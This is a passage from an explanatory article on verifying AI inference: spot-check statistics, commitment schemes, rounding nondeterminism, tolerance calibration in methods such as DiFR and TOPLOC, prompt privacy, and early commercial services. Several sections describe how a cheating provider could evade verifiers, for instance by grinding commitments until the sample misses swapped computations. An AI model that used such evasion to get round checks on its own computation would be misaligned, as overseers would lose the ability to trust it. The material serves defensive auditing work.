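The formula for canaries also applies to spot checks of computations. If a provider cheats on 5% of computations and the customer checks 60 of them at random, the chance of catching the provider at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At 27 seconds each, 60 AFTUNE checks would take 27 minutes.

This assumes that a check always exposes cheating in the request it examines. That is true if the provider replaces the whole model, because every block will be wrong. But suppose Calder, the invented provider, alters only one block in ten on those 5% of requests, and the insurer checks one block per request. Each check has a 0.5% chance of finding the problem, so 60 checks would catch Calder only 26% of the time, and the insurer would need about 600 to reach 95%.

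Sampling makes full proofs more affordable too. Sixty Sable proofs would cost less than four dollars. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) goes further by proving only a sample of a model's layers. Its largest test, on Llama-2-70B, was a single run.

#### Why the provider must commit first

If Calder knew in advance which requests the insurer would check, it could run the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. It could also cheat if it found out after answering but before committing to its records, by running the cheaper model's answer through the right model and saving the resulting numbers as its records. Once the insurer has the hashes, Calder can't replace the records without detection.

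The insurer should also choose the sample itself. Some schemes save a round of messages by deriving the sample from the provider's commitment. A cheating provider can then change an unimportant detail, commit again and repeat until the sample misses the bad computations. In the example with 60 checks, the sample misses them about 4.6% of the time, so Calder would need about 22 attempts on average. Deriving the sample from a random number that a third party publishes after the commitment would also prevent this.

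### Why honest machines get different results

Recomputing a block or an answer doesn't always give the same numbers, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

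GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together, and the order can slightly change the sum. A tiny difference can change which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

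A replay check therefore has to tolerate some differences. In *DiFR*'s main method, the verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and calculates which token the copy would have generated at each position. Over 98% of these tokens normally match the provider's. For the rest, the verifier measures how much higher the copy scored its own token than the provider's. It then compares the average gap with averages from honest runs on acceptable GPUs and software.

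Averaging scores over many tokens lets the verifier tolerate noise without accepting a compressed model, because the noise in the average shrinks as the number of tokens grows while the gap between the models stays the same. As an invented example, suppose honest tokens have an average score of 0.010, a compressed model's tokens average 0.030, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the verifier allows a 1% false-alarm rate, it will catch the compressed model about 87% of the time with 300 tokens and almost always with 1,000.

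In *DiFR*'s experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tolerance depends on which honest runs are used to set it. One ordinary software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and including it would have widened the tolerance enough to hide real compression, so the researchers left it out of their main results.

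*TOPLOC*, an earlier method, stores 258 bytes of data about hidden states for every 32 tokens, and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its designers' tests. *DiFR* reports that *TOPLOC*'s single tolerance for all models fails to catch quantisation. The stored data is probably adequate, since a detector calibrated for each model found 4-bit compression using the data from a few tokens. But hidden states can't show that the promised model chose the words, because a provider can compute those states for text from any source.

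AFTUNE has a tolerance problem too. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding differences between honest runs were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check inference, which would slow many services. They also note that an attacker would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a customer waits.

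Verifiers may be able to remove the tolerance. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. A verifier could then reject any difference, if it knew which hardware and software the provider had used.

### The provider can still read the prompt

These methods check whether the provider computed an answer correctly. Most don't stop the provider from reading the prompt, storing it or passing it on. The "zero knowledge" in a zero-knowledge proof usually means that the customer learns nothing about the weights, but the provider still sees the prompt.

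Auditing can make privacy worse. A provider using AFTUNE has to keep intermediate results until the customer has had a chance to check them, and someone might be able to reconstruct the prompt from those results. A customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement would have to allow an exception. A Sable proof that covers several customers' requests reveals their prompts to everyone who checks it.

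A few designs protect the prompt as well. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers and keeps the prompt private as long as they don't collude. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts with much slower inference methods that already hide the prompt, using homomorphic encryption or several cooperating computers, and adds checks that require little extra computation.

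### Whether anyone sells this yet

Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026, has the closest thing to a commercial service. Xia and colleagues list its reported speed as 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company describes these as alpha results. It limits requests to 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix multiplication, but calls both restrictions temporary.

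Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. FlashProve is a step in that direction, but Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Llama, and there is no sign that Claude customers can request a proof.

A customer that uses an open-weight model can already run replay checks without the provider's help. It sends some requests with the temperature set to zero, which removes the need to share a random seed, and later runs the answers through its own copy of the model on a rented GPU. For the insurer, checking a few dozen letters a month would probably catch a provider that had switched every request to a 4-bit copy.
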